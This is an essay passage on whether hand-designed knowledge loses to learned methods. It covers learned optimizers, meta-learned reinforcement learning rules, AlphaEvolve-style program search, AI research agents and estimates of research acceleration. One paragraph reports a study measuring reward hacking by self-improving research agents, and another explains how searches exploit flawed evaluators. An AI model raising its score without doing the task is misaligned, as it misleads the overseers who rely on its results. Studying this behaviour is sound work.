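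A defender of Sutton can reply that knowledge in data differs from knowledge in an algorithm. A larger network can extract more from the same text, but a faster computer doesn't change a hand-written rule. The rotation experiments support this distinction because they put the same fact in both places. Knowledge in data is more flexible but doesn't come with guarantees. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, augmentation eventually worked as well as a symmetric design when data was scarce. But it didn't change Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponent, and in *Certified World Models* the network needed copies from every direction.

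Training can also take a system beyond the people it learned from, as self-play did for AlphaGo. Rogers objects that text written by a model still depends on people, because the model learned from human text. That is a good objection to unchecked text, but it applies less to mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test provides information that the model didn't already have. Rogers also limits her conclusion to areas where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to represent. In those areas, she wants developers to credit and reward the people who supply it.

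But the reply doesn't apply equally well to all training data. A general collection of web text supports many skills, and bigger models keep learning more from it until new text runs short. A set of worked answers about one kind of spreadsheet mainly improves one skill, and teaching the next skill takes more experts. Deep Blue's builders worked in a similar way, adding features after studying lost games. Sutton's main concern was methods whose progress depends on people's time instead of compute, and by that standard, expert-written data can rely on human knowledge as much as hand-written code does.

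### Is three-dimensional space hand-designed?

In early 2026, the computer vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann argued that systems trained to map perception directly to action will absorb much of the field, and that three-dimensional (3D) models of a scene are a hand-crafted representation of the kind Sutton warned about. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from Brown University, objects that 3D structure is a physical property that people can measure, unlike a grammar that linguists invented. For example, doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, although a computer has reconstructed it from X-rays.

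The reply also argues that 3D data is more efficient. Some systems that generate 3D objects train on fewer than a million examples, while image generators train on billions of pictures. These numbers are weak evidence, because one 3D object contains far more information than one picture and the systems do different jobs. The reply concedes that the advantage still needs to be measured properly, and that some of the 3D systems it cites had first trained on ordinary pictures.

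Designers don't need to build something into a system just because it is real. Rotation symmetry is as real as 3D space, and AlphaFold 3's developers were still better off leaving it out of the network. The reply is more convincing as an argument for training on 3D measurements, which leaves a general network free to form its own representation, than as an argument for requiring every vision system to build a 3D model on the way to its answer. Researchers could compare the two approaches by training both kinds of system for the same task, such as handling objects with a robot hand, and checking whether the gap in error narrows as data and compute increase.

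## Can the learning rule itself be learned?

Designers nearly always train a network with an update rule that people wrote, whether or not they build knowledge into the network. Meta-learning uses training to choose the rule as well. If Sutton's argument also applies to learning rules, a rule found with enough compute should eventually outperform the ones people write.

### Two loops

Meta-learning has an inner loop of ordinary training, in which the current rule updates a network's weights θ, and an outer loop that adjusts φ, the numbers that define the rule. If g is the gradient and u is the rule, each inner step is

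θ ← θ − u(g; φ)

and the outer loop tries to minimize the meta-objective

J(φ) = the average, over many training tasks, of the loss after T inner steps

When φ is just a step size, this is the tuning researchers already do. But a learned rule can have thousands of numbers in φ, too many to tune by trying every combination, so the outer loop also needs a gradient.

That gradient is hard to get. A small change to the first update alters the weights, which alters the next gradient and the next update, and so on to the end of the run. By the chain rule, the effect of that first change on the final loss includes a product with one factor for every later step. In a network with a single weight θ and the loss ½θ², each step of gradient descent multiplies both the weight and any small disturbance in it by 1 − η, where η is the step size. Over 2,000 steps, a disturbance shrinks to about two billionths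 of its original size if η = 0.01 (a factor of 0.99 per step), but grows about 440 million times if η = 2.01 (a factor of −1.01). In a real network the factors differ between directions and change during training, so a gradient calculated through a long run can vanish, explode or change sharply when φ changes slightly.

Many researchers therefore use evolution strategies, which estimate the slope by trying small changes to the rule. Suppose raising one number in the rule by 0.01 gives a final loss of 2.30 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 2.34. The slope is about (2.30 − 2.34) / 0.02 = −2, so the number should go up. In practice, researchers change all the numbers at once in random directions and average over many trials. Averaging smooths out the wild swings, but every trial needs its own inner training run. A variant called persistent evolution strategies updates the rule every few dozen inner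 steps instead of waiting for the run to finish, and keeps a record of earlier changes to account for their delayed effects.

### Adam, Muon and a network in their place

Adam, the hand-designed optimizer behind AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. With common settings and without some small corrections, its update is:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

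v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ − η × m/√v

The ratio m/√v settles at 1 whether a weight's gradient is always 0.001 or always 10, so the step doesn't depend on the gradient's scale. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the values mostly cancel in m, and the steps are about a twentieth as large. AdamW adds weight decay to this step.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a running average of the gradients for a whole table of weights. Mathematicians can break such an average down into independent patterns, each with its own strength. A few strong patterns usually dominate, and Muon makes all the strengths nearly equal so that rare patterns also affect the update. It does this approximately, by scaling the table down and then applying a short formula five times, which changes each strength s to

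3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A pattern with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts about ten times stronger, at 0.995, ends at almost the same strength, 0.70. Muon uses Adam for weights that don't form tables.

A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small network. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the design that several recent ones share. For each weight, the network receives 39 numbers, including the gradient, the weight itself, running averages with short and long memories, and averages over the weight's row and column. It has two layers of four units and fewer than 200 adjustable numbers in total. Its two outputs, a direction d and a magnitude s, determine how much to subtract from the weight:

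0.001 × d × e^(0.001 × s)

The same tiny network updates every weight, so it can train models of any size. People chose its inputs, and in the version that *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline, some of those inputs are essentially Adam's step, m/√v. Meta-training determines how the network combines quantities that optimizer designers already considered useful.

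### VeLO and the limits of scale

The largest attempt to learn an optimizer was Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). It used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), which Moudgil and colleagues put at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. An LSTM takes summary statistics about each table of weights, along with the loss and the fraction of training completed, and generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the table's entries. The optimizer was trained on randomly generated combinations of networks, datasets and objectives, and some of those networks were themselves learned optimizers.

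Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It also beat a variant of AdamW on over 85% of the tasks, even though that optimizer's settings had been tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

These advantages disappeared on larger models. VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers at around 500 million weights, and very few of its meta-training tasks had used models even 5% of that size. On a language model with eight billion weights, it was unstable and made less progress per step than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, although it used four times as much data per step. It also got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

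An independent test was less favorable to VeLO even at moderate sizes. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four standard workloads. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one, predicting properties of molecules. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam. VeLO also must be given the planned number of steps in advance, and its results depended heavily on that number. Giving it a smaller number let it reach the training target on one workload but made it miss the target on another. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO's original tests were too similar to its training tasks.

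Metz and colleagues had drawn a much more optimistic lesson and expected meta-learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of the training process as compute and data grew. Their own results showed that this would take a lot of compute, since an optimizer's training tasks are themselves training runs. A collection of tasks that included many billion-weight models would need far more compute than VeLO's did.

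### How a cheaper optimizer went further

Celo2 appeared in February 2026. Its meta-training took only 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with nearly three million chip-hours (4,000 TPU-months) for VeLO. It was meta-trained on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues then used the fixed rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. Training was stable, and the model reached a lower loss than with AdamW or VeLO. On a 50,000-step ImageNet task, Celo2 matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

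Most of Celo2's improvement over VeLO came from people designing parts of the optimizer by hand instead of having the network learn them. The user sets the step size and its schedule. The optimizer rescales each update to a standard size, so a network trained on tiny tasks can't take steps that are far too large on big ones. Before that rescaling, Celo2 applies Muon's equalizing step to the network's output. It uses AdamW for biases, embeddings and similar weights.

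The team measured the effects of some of these choices on a language model with 30 million weights, using a version without the Muon step. The full recipe reached a loss of 3.81. The loss was 3.96 without the rescaling, and 4.42 without a form of data augmentation that multiplies the inner networks' starting weights by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000. Widening the learned network's layers from four units to eight reduced the loss from 4.13 to 3.81, but 32 units did slightly worse than eight.

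A comparison with Muon comes closer to isolating what the learned part contributes. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in feeding the learned network's output, instead of a running average of gradients, into the equalizing step. On a language model with 124 million weights, this version finished with a loss of 3.3559, Muon with 3.3564, and the standard version of Celo2 with 3.3679. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned network had almost no advantage over the running average.

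So better hand-designed structure, including a step copied from a rival, achieved what a vast amount of compute had not. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone will produce a general optimizer, but it doesn't show that scale is useless, because nobody has given Celo2's structure anything like VeLO's compute. The two optimizers also had different jobs, since VeLO had to choose its own step sizes and Celo2 did not. In a later test without tuning for each task, a small vision transformer scored 35.2% on the image benchmark CIFAR-100 with VeLO and 15.9% with Celo2. That comparison probably favors VeLO, whose meta-training included both CIFAR-100 and vision transformers.

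### Learning from Muon, then competing with it

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to fix another weakness of learned optimizers, their behavior late in long runs. Inner training usually starts from random weights, so the outer loop uses much of its compute on early steps that the rule already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the inner network at the point where its loss was lowest and starts most later runs from there. This trains the rule more on the stage where inner training tends to go wrong.

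On its own, the change made meta-training unstable, because a poor rule's errors build up over a long run. The team therefore gave the rule a hand-designed teacher. At first the teacher makes all the updates and the learned rule only imitates them. Control then shifts gradually to the learned rule, while the objective shifts from imitation to reducing the task's loss. Matching the direction of the teacher's updates mattered more than matching their size. Muon was the best teacher for Celo2's design, while Adam was better for a simpler design that treats each weight separately.

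With ELO, a Celo2-style optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon did better, but ELO still clearly improved on the original Celo2. On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 76.4% accuracy with ELO and 74.0% with AdamW, each with its best amount of image augmentation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They think larger-scale meta-training is crucial to fixing this, but they trained theirs only on the same four tiny image problems.

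### What about the cost of tuning?

A learned optimizer could be worth using even if it never clearly outperforms a hand-designed one, because finding good settings for a hand-designed one takes many trial runs. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) compares the computing time each requires. Its optimizer keeps average gradients for separate past periods, and a network with about 37,000 weights sets how much each average contributes to the next update. Meta-training this optimizer took 0.87 GPU-hours. Trying 17 AdamW settings for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 took 7.52 GPU-hours, 8.6 times as long.

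With the extra time, the tuned AdamW reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the learned optimizer and 25.4% for Adam with its standard settings. Over all 12 test tasks, the learned optimizer improved on standard Adam by an average of 5.3%, while the best tuned alternative improved on it by 3.7%. Nine of those tasks were small graph networks, and the 5.3% average includes two language models whose embeddings and output layer were trained with Adam. The 0.87 hours also exclude any time the researchers spent designing the learned optimizer.

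There is little evidence about how the savings would carry over to larger models, which are expensive to tune. On a version of the language model BERT with 110 million weights, the learned optimizer and Adam tied at a loss of 7.41. A much smaller version had reached 3.46, which suggests that neither optimizer trained the larger one properly.

| Learned optimizer | Cost of meta-training | What the user sets | Largest language model tested | Result there |
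|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | 4,000 TPU-months | Number of steps, sometimes weight decay | 8 billion weights | Worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer |
| Celo2 (February 2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | Step size, schedule, weight decay | 1.3 billion | Better than AdamW |
| Celo2 with ELO (July 2026) | 6.4 GPU-hours | Step size, schedule, weight decay | 1.3 billion | Better than AdamW, worse than Muon |
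| Choi and colleagues' (October 2026) | 0.87 GPU-hours | Nothing for each task | 110 million | Tied with Adam |

### Learning what to predict

In reinforcement learning, an optimizer is only part of the learning rule. Nobody gives the agent the right answers, so the rule also has to turn rewards into training targets. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) see particular promise for meta-learning in this field, because researchers often borrow its algorithms from other kinds of learning, where those algorithms fit better.

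Most hand-designed rules rely on a value function, a forecast of the total reward still to come. Suppose an agent forecasts 4, then takes an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to a position where it forecasts 5. If rewards are discounted by 10% for each step of delay, the new target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. This is higher than 4, so the rule raises the old forecast and makes the action more likely. People invented both the value function and this way of updating it.

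*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tried to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The resulting rule, learned in toy environments, worked reasonably well on Atari games, but not as well as the best hand-designed rules. Two years later, methods that started with little built-in structure still did not match the best hand-designed rules.

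That changed with DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. Each agent produces action probabilities, some conventional forecasts (such as the value of an action), and lists of numbers with no preset meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's outputs and the rewards that followed, and sets targets for the action probabilities and the lists of numbers. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards those targets. The meta-network does the job that the formula 1 + 0.9 × 5 did above. It starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn from random targets.

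The outer loop runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it earn more reward. The team calculated the gradient for these adjustments by backpropagation, unlike VeLO's developers. To keep the calculation manageable, they went back through only 20 of an agent's updates at a time. This limit also shortens the chain of multiplied factors that makes long runs unstable, but the gradient misses effects that take more than 20 updates to appear.

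The team learned the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, where it scored 13.86, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. This score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. In a game where random play earns 100 points and the human earns 1,100, a score of 13.86 would mean 13,960 points.

Disco57 came from the same games, so testing it on other games is fairer. The team froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on other games with very different images and controls, including the text-based dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider set of environments that included ProcGen and three-dimensional mazes, and it was even stronger. Performance rose with the number, variety and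 difficulty of the environments used for discovery, and with the total amount of experience. These results fit Metz and colleagues' expectations better than VeLO's did.

Human concepts still mattered, though. When the team removed the conventional value function and left the system with only its own predictions, the resulting rule performed worse. DiscoRL had discovered useful things to predict beyond reward, but these didn't fully replace the human-designed value function. People also designed the agents' architectures and the method used in the outer loop.

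### What do the learned rules do, and who uses them?

Researchers know some of what these rules do but can't write most of them down as short formulas. DiscoRL's unnamed predictions carry information about the fairly near future, such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent will soon be between actions. A standard value function adds up all future reward and doesn't single these out. These findings show what the predictions are related to, but not how the meta-network turns them into targets.

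VeLO's developers likewise had to study their optimizer from the outside. They found that it starts with small steps, enlarges them and then shrinks them again, as hand-written schedules often do. Less conventionally, its step sizes for different tables in the same network can differ by a factor of a million. Because the meta-objective counts only the final loss, the loss sometimes levels off or even rises in the middle of a run and then falls sharply just before the end, so an engineer watching the run couldn't easily tell normal behavior from a failure.

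Simpler rules have been easier to explain. In 2020, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues reverse-engineered small learned optimizers and found familiar techniques, including running averages of gradients and step-size schedules, along with a new way of adapting the step. In reinforcement learning, researchers have replaced just one component of a hand-designed rule with a learned function, studied the function's shape, and written a formula that imitates it. People can read and check such a formula, and they can do the same with the optimizers that AI systems now write as code.

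No leading laboratory has publicly reported training a flagship model with a learned rule of this kind. Private use is possible, but Huang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that hand-designed optimizers remain the dominant choice in practice. For example, the published recipe for K2-Horizon uses AdamW, and the one for Kimi K2 uses a version of Muon. DeepMind has released Disco103's weights and code for anyone to use, so access isn't the obstacle. For language models, a more likely reason is that learned optimizers have been least reliable on large models and long runs, where a failure wastes the most compute. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and its Muon step makes training take about 1.3 times as long. A large saving in compute would easily justify these drawbacks, but at 1.3 billion weights Muon still gives a lower loss than Celo2.

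## Can AI systems do the designing?

An AI system can write a new algorithm as ordinary code instead of storing it in weights. People can then run, test and edit the code, even though no person worked out its steps.

### How program search works

Most algorithms of this kind come from program search. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program, the evaluator, to score the results. The search shows a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and the model proposes a change. The evaluator scores the new version's results, and the search keeps that version if the score is good enough. The process then repeats with the programs the search has kept.

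Suppose the task is to pack items of sizes 4, 5, 6 and 5 into as few boxes of size 10 as possible. The starting program puts each item into the first box with room. The 4 and the first 5 share a box, the 6 takes a second box, and the last 5 needs a third. The model then generates a version that first sorts the items from largest to smallest. Now the 6 goes into the first box, both 5s fill the second, and the 4 fits beside the 6. The new version needs only two boxes, so the search keeps it.

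The evaluator has to check that every item is packed and that no box is too full, as well as count the boxes. If it only counted boxes, a program that packed nothing would get the best score. It also needs many sets of items, so that a program can't score well by suiting just one. A search may try thousands of programs and keeps whatever scores well, so it is likely to find any flaw in the scoring. The method therefore works best where a computer can check an answer quickly and reliably.

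### From architectures to whole programs

Neural architecture search was an early form of automated design. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) traces its deep-learning version to Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, who trained one network to propose architectures for others. The resulting networks were competitive with hand-designed ones, but the search took a huge amount of compute. Later methods needed less compute, but people still had to write the list of options to search. Several studies found that this list mattered at least as much as the search method.

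In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for faster matrix multiplication into a game for a version of AlphaZero. Each move added one multiplication to the method, so a shorter game meant a faster algorithm. FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a language model to write code instead. One of its problems was to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. It produced a short function for choosing the points, so mathematicians could study how the set was built. It also found rules for packing items that arrive one at a time and so can't be sorted first.

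### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files, whereas FunSearch changed one function at a time. Google's Gemini models propose the changes, and the search keeps a varied collection of programs as well as the highest scorers, so that it continues to explore different ideas.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method takes. In 1969, Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 table of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

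| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Any numbers, or blocks of a larger matrix |
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | Any numbers, or blocks |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | Ordinary numbers, but not blocks |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, including blocks |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers, including blocks |

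Waksman's method relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is not generally true of matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks. A method that works on blocks saves more as matrices grow. Splitting a 4,096×4,096 matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and then splitting each block the same way, reaches single numbers after six rounds, so AlphaEvolve's method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. That figure ignores additions and the extra arithmetic that complex numbers require, and the result has not made ordinary AI training 12% cheaper.

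Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon published a version of the 48-multiplication algorithm that doesn't need complex numbers. By the end of 2025, nobody had published an algorithm that used fewer multiplications for general 4×4 blocks. Some of AlphaEvolve's other records were soon beaten. Robert Gerbicz improved on its result on sums and differences of sets of numbers within weeks. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

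The gains on Google's own systems were small in percentage terms but valuable at Google's size. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

### Agents that improve training methods

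*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that carried out the whole process of machine-learning research, from choosing an experiment to deciding what to try next. The agents had specialties such as architecture, optimization and data, and they ran 1,197 trials on three small training tasks without human help. They reduced a language model's prediction error by 0.81%, raised another model's benchmark score by 38.7%, and cut the time needed to train an image classifier by 4.59%.

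The 38.7% gain began when an agent noticed that the starting recipe used slow attention software and switched to a faster alternative. Later agents spent the time saved on more training text. A single trial that did this produced just over half of the total gain. This is useful engineering, but a recipe without the slow software would have less to gain from it. In the image task, one improvement was to skip accuracy checks used only for logging. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer.

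Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an unusual vision transformer. Its attention compares channels, which are different measurements of the picture, instead of places in it. Accuracy on the small image set CIFAR-10 rose by 27 percentage points, and 79.5% of that gain came from the agent's first idea, adding a feedforward layer to each attention block. Standard transformers already have this layer. The agent went against common practice once, when it found that one attention head worked better than several, but earlier work on this kind of attention had found the same.

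Some of the agent's choices didn't carry over to other networks and datasets. Three training settings that had helped on CIFAR-10 made results worse when the agent moved to a network about four times as large and a dataset with 100 classes instead of ten. Since the network and the data changed together, either could be the cause. The agent didn't recheck these settings until a person told it to. On the much larger ImageNet, only two of its 18 ideas passed, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91% in a network with 20% more weights. By contrast, the architecture that Liu and colleagues' agents designed kept its advantage in a much larger model, so gains from small experiments sometimes carry over.

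### Tuning or new ideas?

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate changes in how a training run is carried out, such as a longer run or a different learning rate, from changes in how a model learns, such as a new loss or update rule. Agents had four hours on one GPU to improve the training code in each of ten research projects. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with an evaluator that the agents couldn't access.

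A score of 0.1 means the new code does as well as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. The mean over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than 40% of attempts did worse than the original code. However, in one task even an excellent new algorithm would score far below 1, because a perfect result would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. The systems tested also predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

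Of the 263 submissions with changes the researchers could classify, 141 didn't change the learning method. These averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the rest. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of changing it. Models also changed it more often when given more time to reason, in 8% of submissions at the lowest setting and about 64% at the two highest.

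The most successful changes applied known ideas where the original code didn't. In one project, the original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve board puzzles, and the model solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents generated puzzles, labeled each position with its best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. The model then solved all of the test puzzles. The agents supplied the correct moves themselves, whereas people had supplied the intermediate steps that made training succeed for multiplication and parity. The agents could do this only because a program could find the correct moves.

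Agents can also improve the code that controls how they do research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI let an agent propose 99 rewrites of a simpler research agent over eight days. The language models stayed fixed, and only the surrounding code changed, including the parts that determined how the agent chose its next experiment and what it remembered. The search accepted seven rewrites. The final version matched or beat the company's own agent, which people had developed over two years, on four benchmarks not used to select rewrites. One of these was weather forecasting, which didn't resemble the tasks used for selection.

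The process was recursive in that each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the company's human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites in the main run. When the researchers gave that job to one of the improved agents, it still found improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it did the job better than the human-designed agent. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can improve research code, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier.

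Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task better. On tasks outside the selection set, the rate fell from 55% to 32% for the best agent, compared with 39% for the company's agent. The search did not aim to reduce reward hacking, but it judged each agent by scores the agent couldn't see, which may have favored legitimate solutions.

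### Does hand-built search machinery still help?

Program search also has hand-designed parts, including rules for which programs to keep, how to combine them and what to ask the model. If Sutton is right, these rules should matter less as models improve. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten language models on problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Its method drops most of these hand-designed parts. It asks the model for a new program, tells it how well the program performed, and regularly has it summarize what it has learned.

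The researchers gave each search method a score for how much hand-designed structure it has. They then measured how steeply its results improved as the language model got stronger:

| Search method | Hand-designed structure | Improvement with stronger models, city routes | Extra route length with GPT-5-mini, 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 4.77% |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.50% |
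| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 6.76% |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 7.98% |

The order is the same in every column, which fits Sutton's prediction. But the third column depends on the researchers' definition of performance, which is 1 divided by the extra route length. Cutting the extra length from 10% to 5% raises performance from 10 to 20, and cutting it from 5% to 2.5% raises it from 20 to 40, although the second cut shortens the route by half as much. This favors methods that do well with the strongest models. The last column avoids this problem, and SimpleEvol also came first in the other five comparisons with GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini, the strongest model tested, dates from 2025.

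Even SimpleEvol needs some structure. When it ran on a weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, its routes on a delivery-route problem were 3.08% longer than the reference solutions with a reminder of the best program so far, and 11.49% longer without one. A stronger model might not need the reminder. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, removing the shared record of earlier trials reduced the number of improvements from 16 to 3 in 200 trials. Human-chosen specialties also helped, since ten agents with identical instructions found only ten improvements.

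Jeong and colleagues also found a use for older search methods. In their system, a language model designs a network and lists alternatives for each part, and then a conventional search tests combinations. The model's proposals improved quickly and then leveled off, and the conventional search usually found further gains. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the search reduced the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. Together these studies suggest that rules for how a model should invent a program are becoming unnecessary. Keeping good records and testing combinations systematically still help, at least for the models tested so far.

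### How much faster is research at the laboratories?

Benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score, whereas laboratories can observe their own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that, for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If researchers give better agents harder tasks, the rates understate the improvement.

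In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such internal figures with benchmark-based forecasts of the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes 80% of the time. The forecast was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but this one is big enough to make benchmarks a poor guide to how much research an agent can do alone.

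*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, uses internal data to study how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that the models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before.

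The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The trend may also have a different shape. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests that one large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, would fit the data quite well.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Forum commenter Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's charts show roughly eight times as many lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled out. The commenter sees this as evidence against METR's conclusion. The evidence is weak, because the two companies may work differently and a better experiment can be worth more than several quick ones. But it is consistent with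 a bottleneck elsewhere, such as the compute needed to run experiments.

Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that faster coding could raise people's output only so far if other work strictly limited how much code they could use. For example, someone who spends half the day coding and half on other work that every piece of code requires could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would mean that much of the new code needs less of this other work, or that much of it adds little.

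### Does anyone understand the code?

AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs at Google shows what readable code can offer. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The job goes to a suitable machine with the highest score:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Suppose a job needs two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with four processors and 8 gigabytes free gives c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with four processors and 40 gigabytes free gives m = 0.1 and a score of −5.8. The rule selects the first machine because the job would use the same fraction of its free processors and free memory. Putting such jobs on the second machine would use up its processors and leave most of its memory unusable.

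An engineer can work this out in a few minutes, predict what the rule will do with an unusual job, and change one term if it causes trouble. Novikov and colleagues give this as one reason Google chose the rule over a network trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers can also copy and test a network's weights, but they can rarely explain them so briefly.

Readable code can still be hard to understand. A patient reader can multiply out AlphaEvolve's 48 products and confirm that they give the right answer, but this doesn't show why 48 are enough or whether 47 would be. An agent's notes don't always explain its choices either. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small change to the current one.

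The amount of code is also a problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that can write entire files. If a team produces eight times as much code and spends the same time reading it, each line gets an eighth of the reading time. Researchers already delegate some of the reading to AI. Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to classify what each submission to their benchmark had changed, so their finding that most agents did not change the learning method relies on one AI system's reading of code that other AI systems wrote.

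## What is lost when nobody knows how a system works?

An engineer can read AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs and work out what it will do with an unusual job, but nobody can do this with the billions of weights in a language model. Critics say that such systems are harder to prove safe, that their failures are harder to foresee, and that a field learns less from successes it can't explain. The evidence is much better for some of these complaints than for others, and several also apply to software that people wrote.

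### Proofs that cover every input

Testing a program checks only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. For example, the one-line rectangle program outputs "tall" if the height is greater than the width. Its programmer may want to be sure that stretching a tall rectangle upwards never makes it "wide". The programmer can prove this for infinitely many rectangles at once, because the new height is greater than the old height, which was already greater than the width.

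For a trained network, a verifier (a program that looks for proofs) starts by calculating limits on the value of each unit. Consider a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

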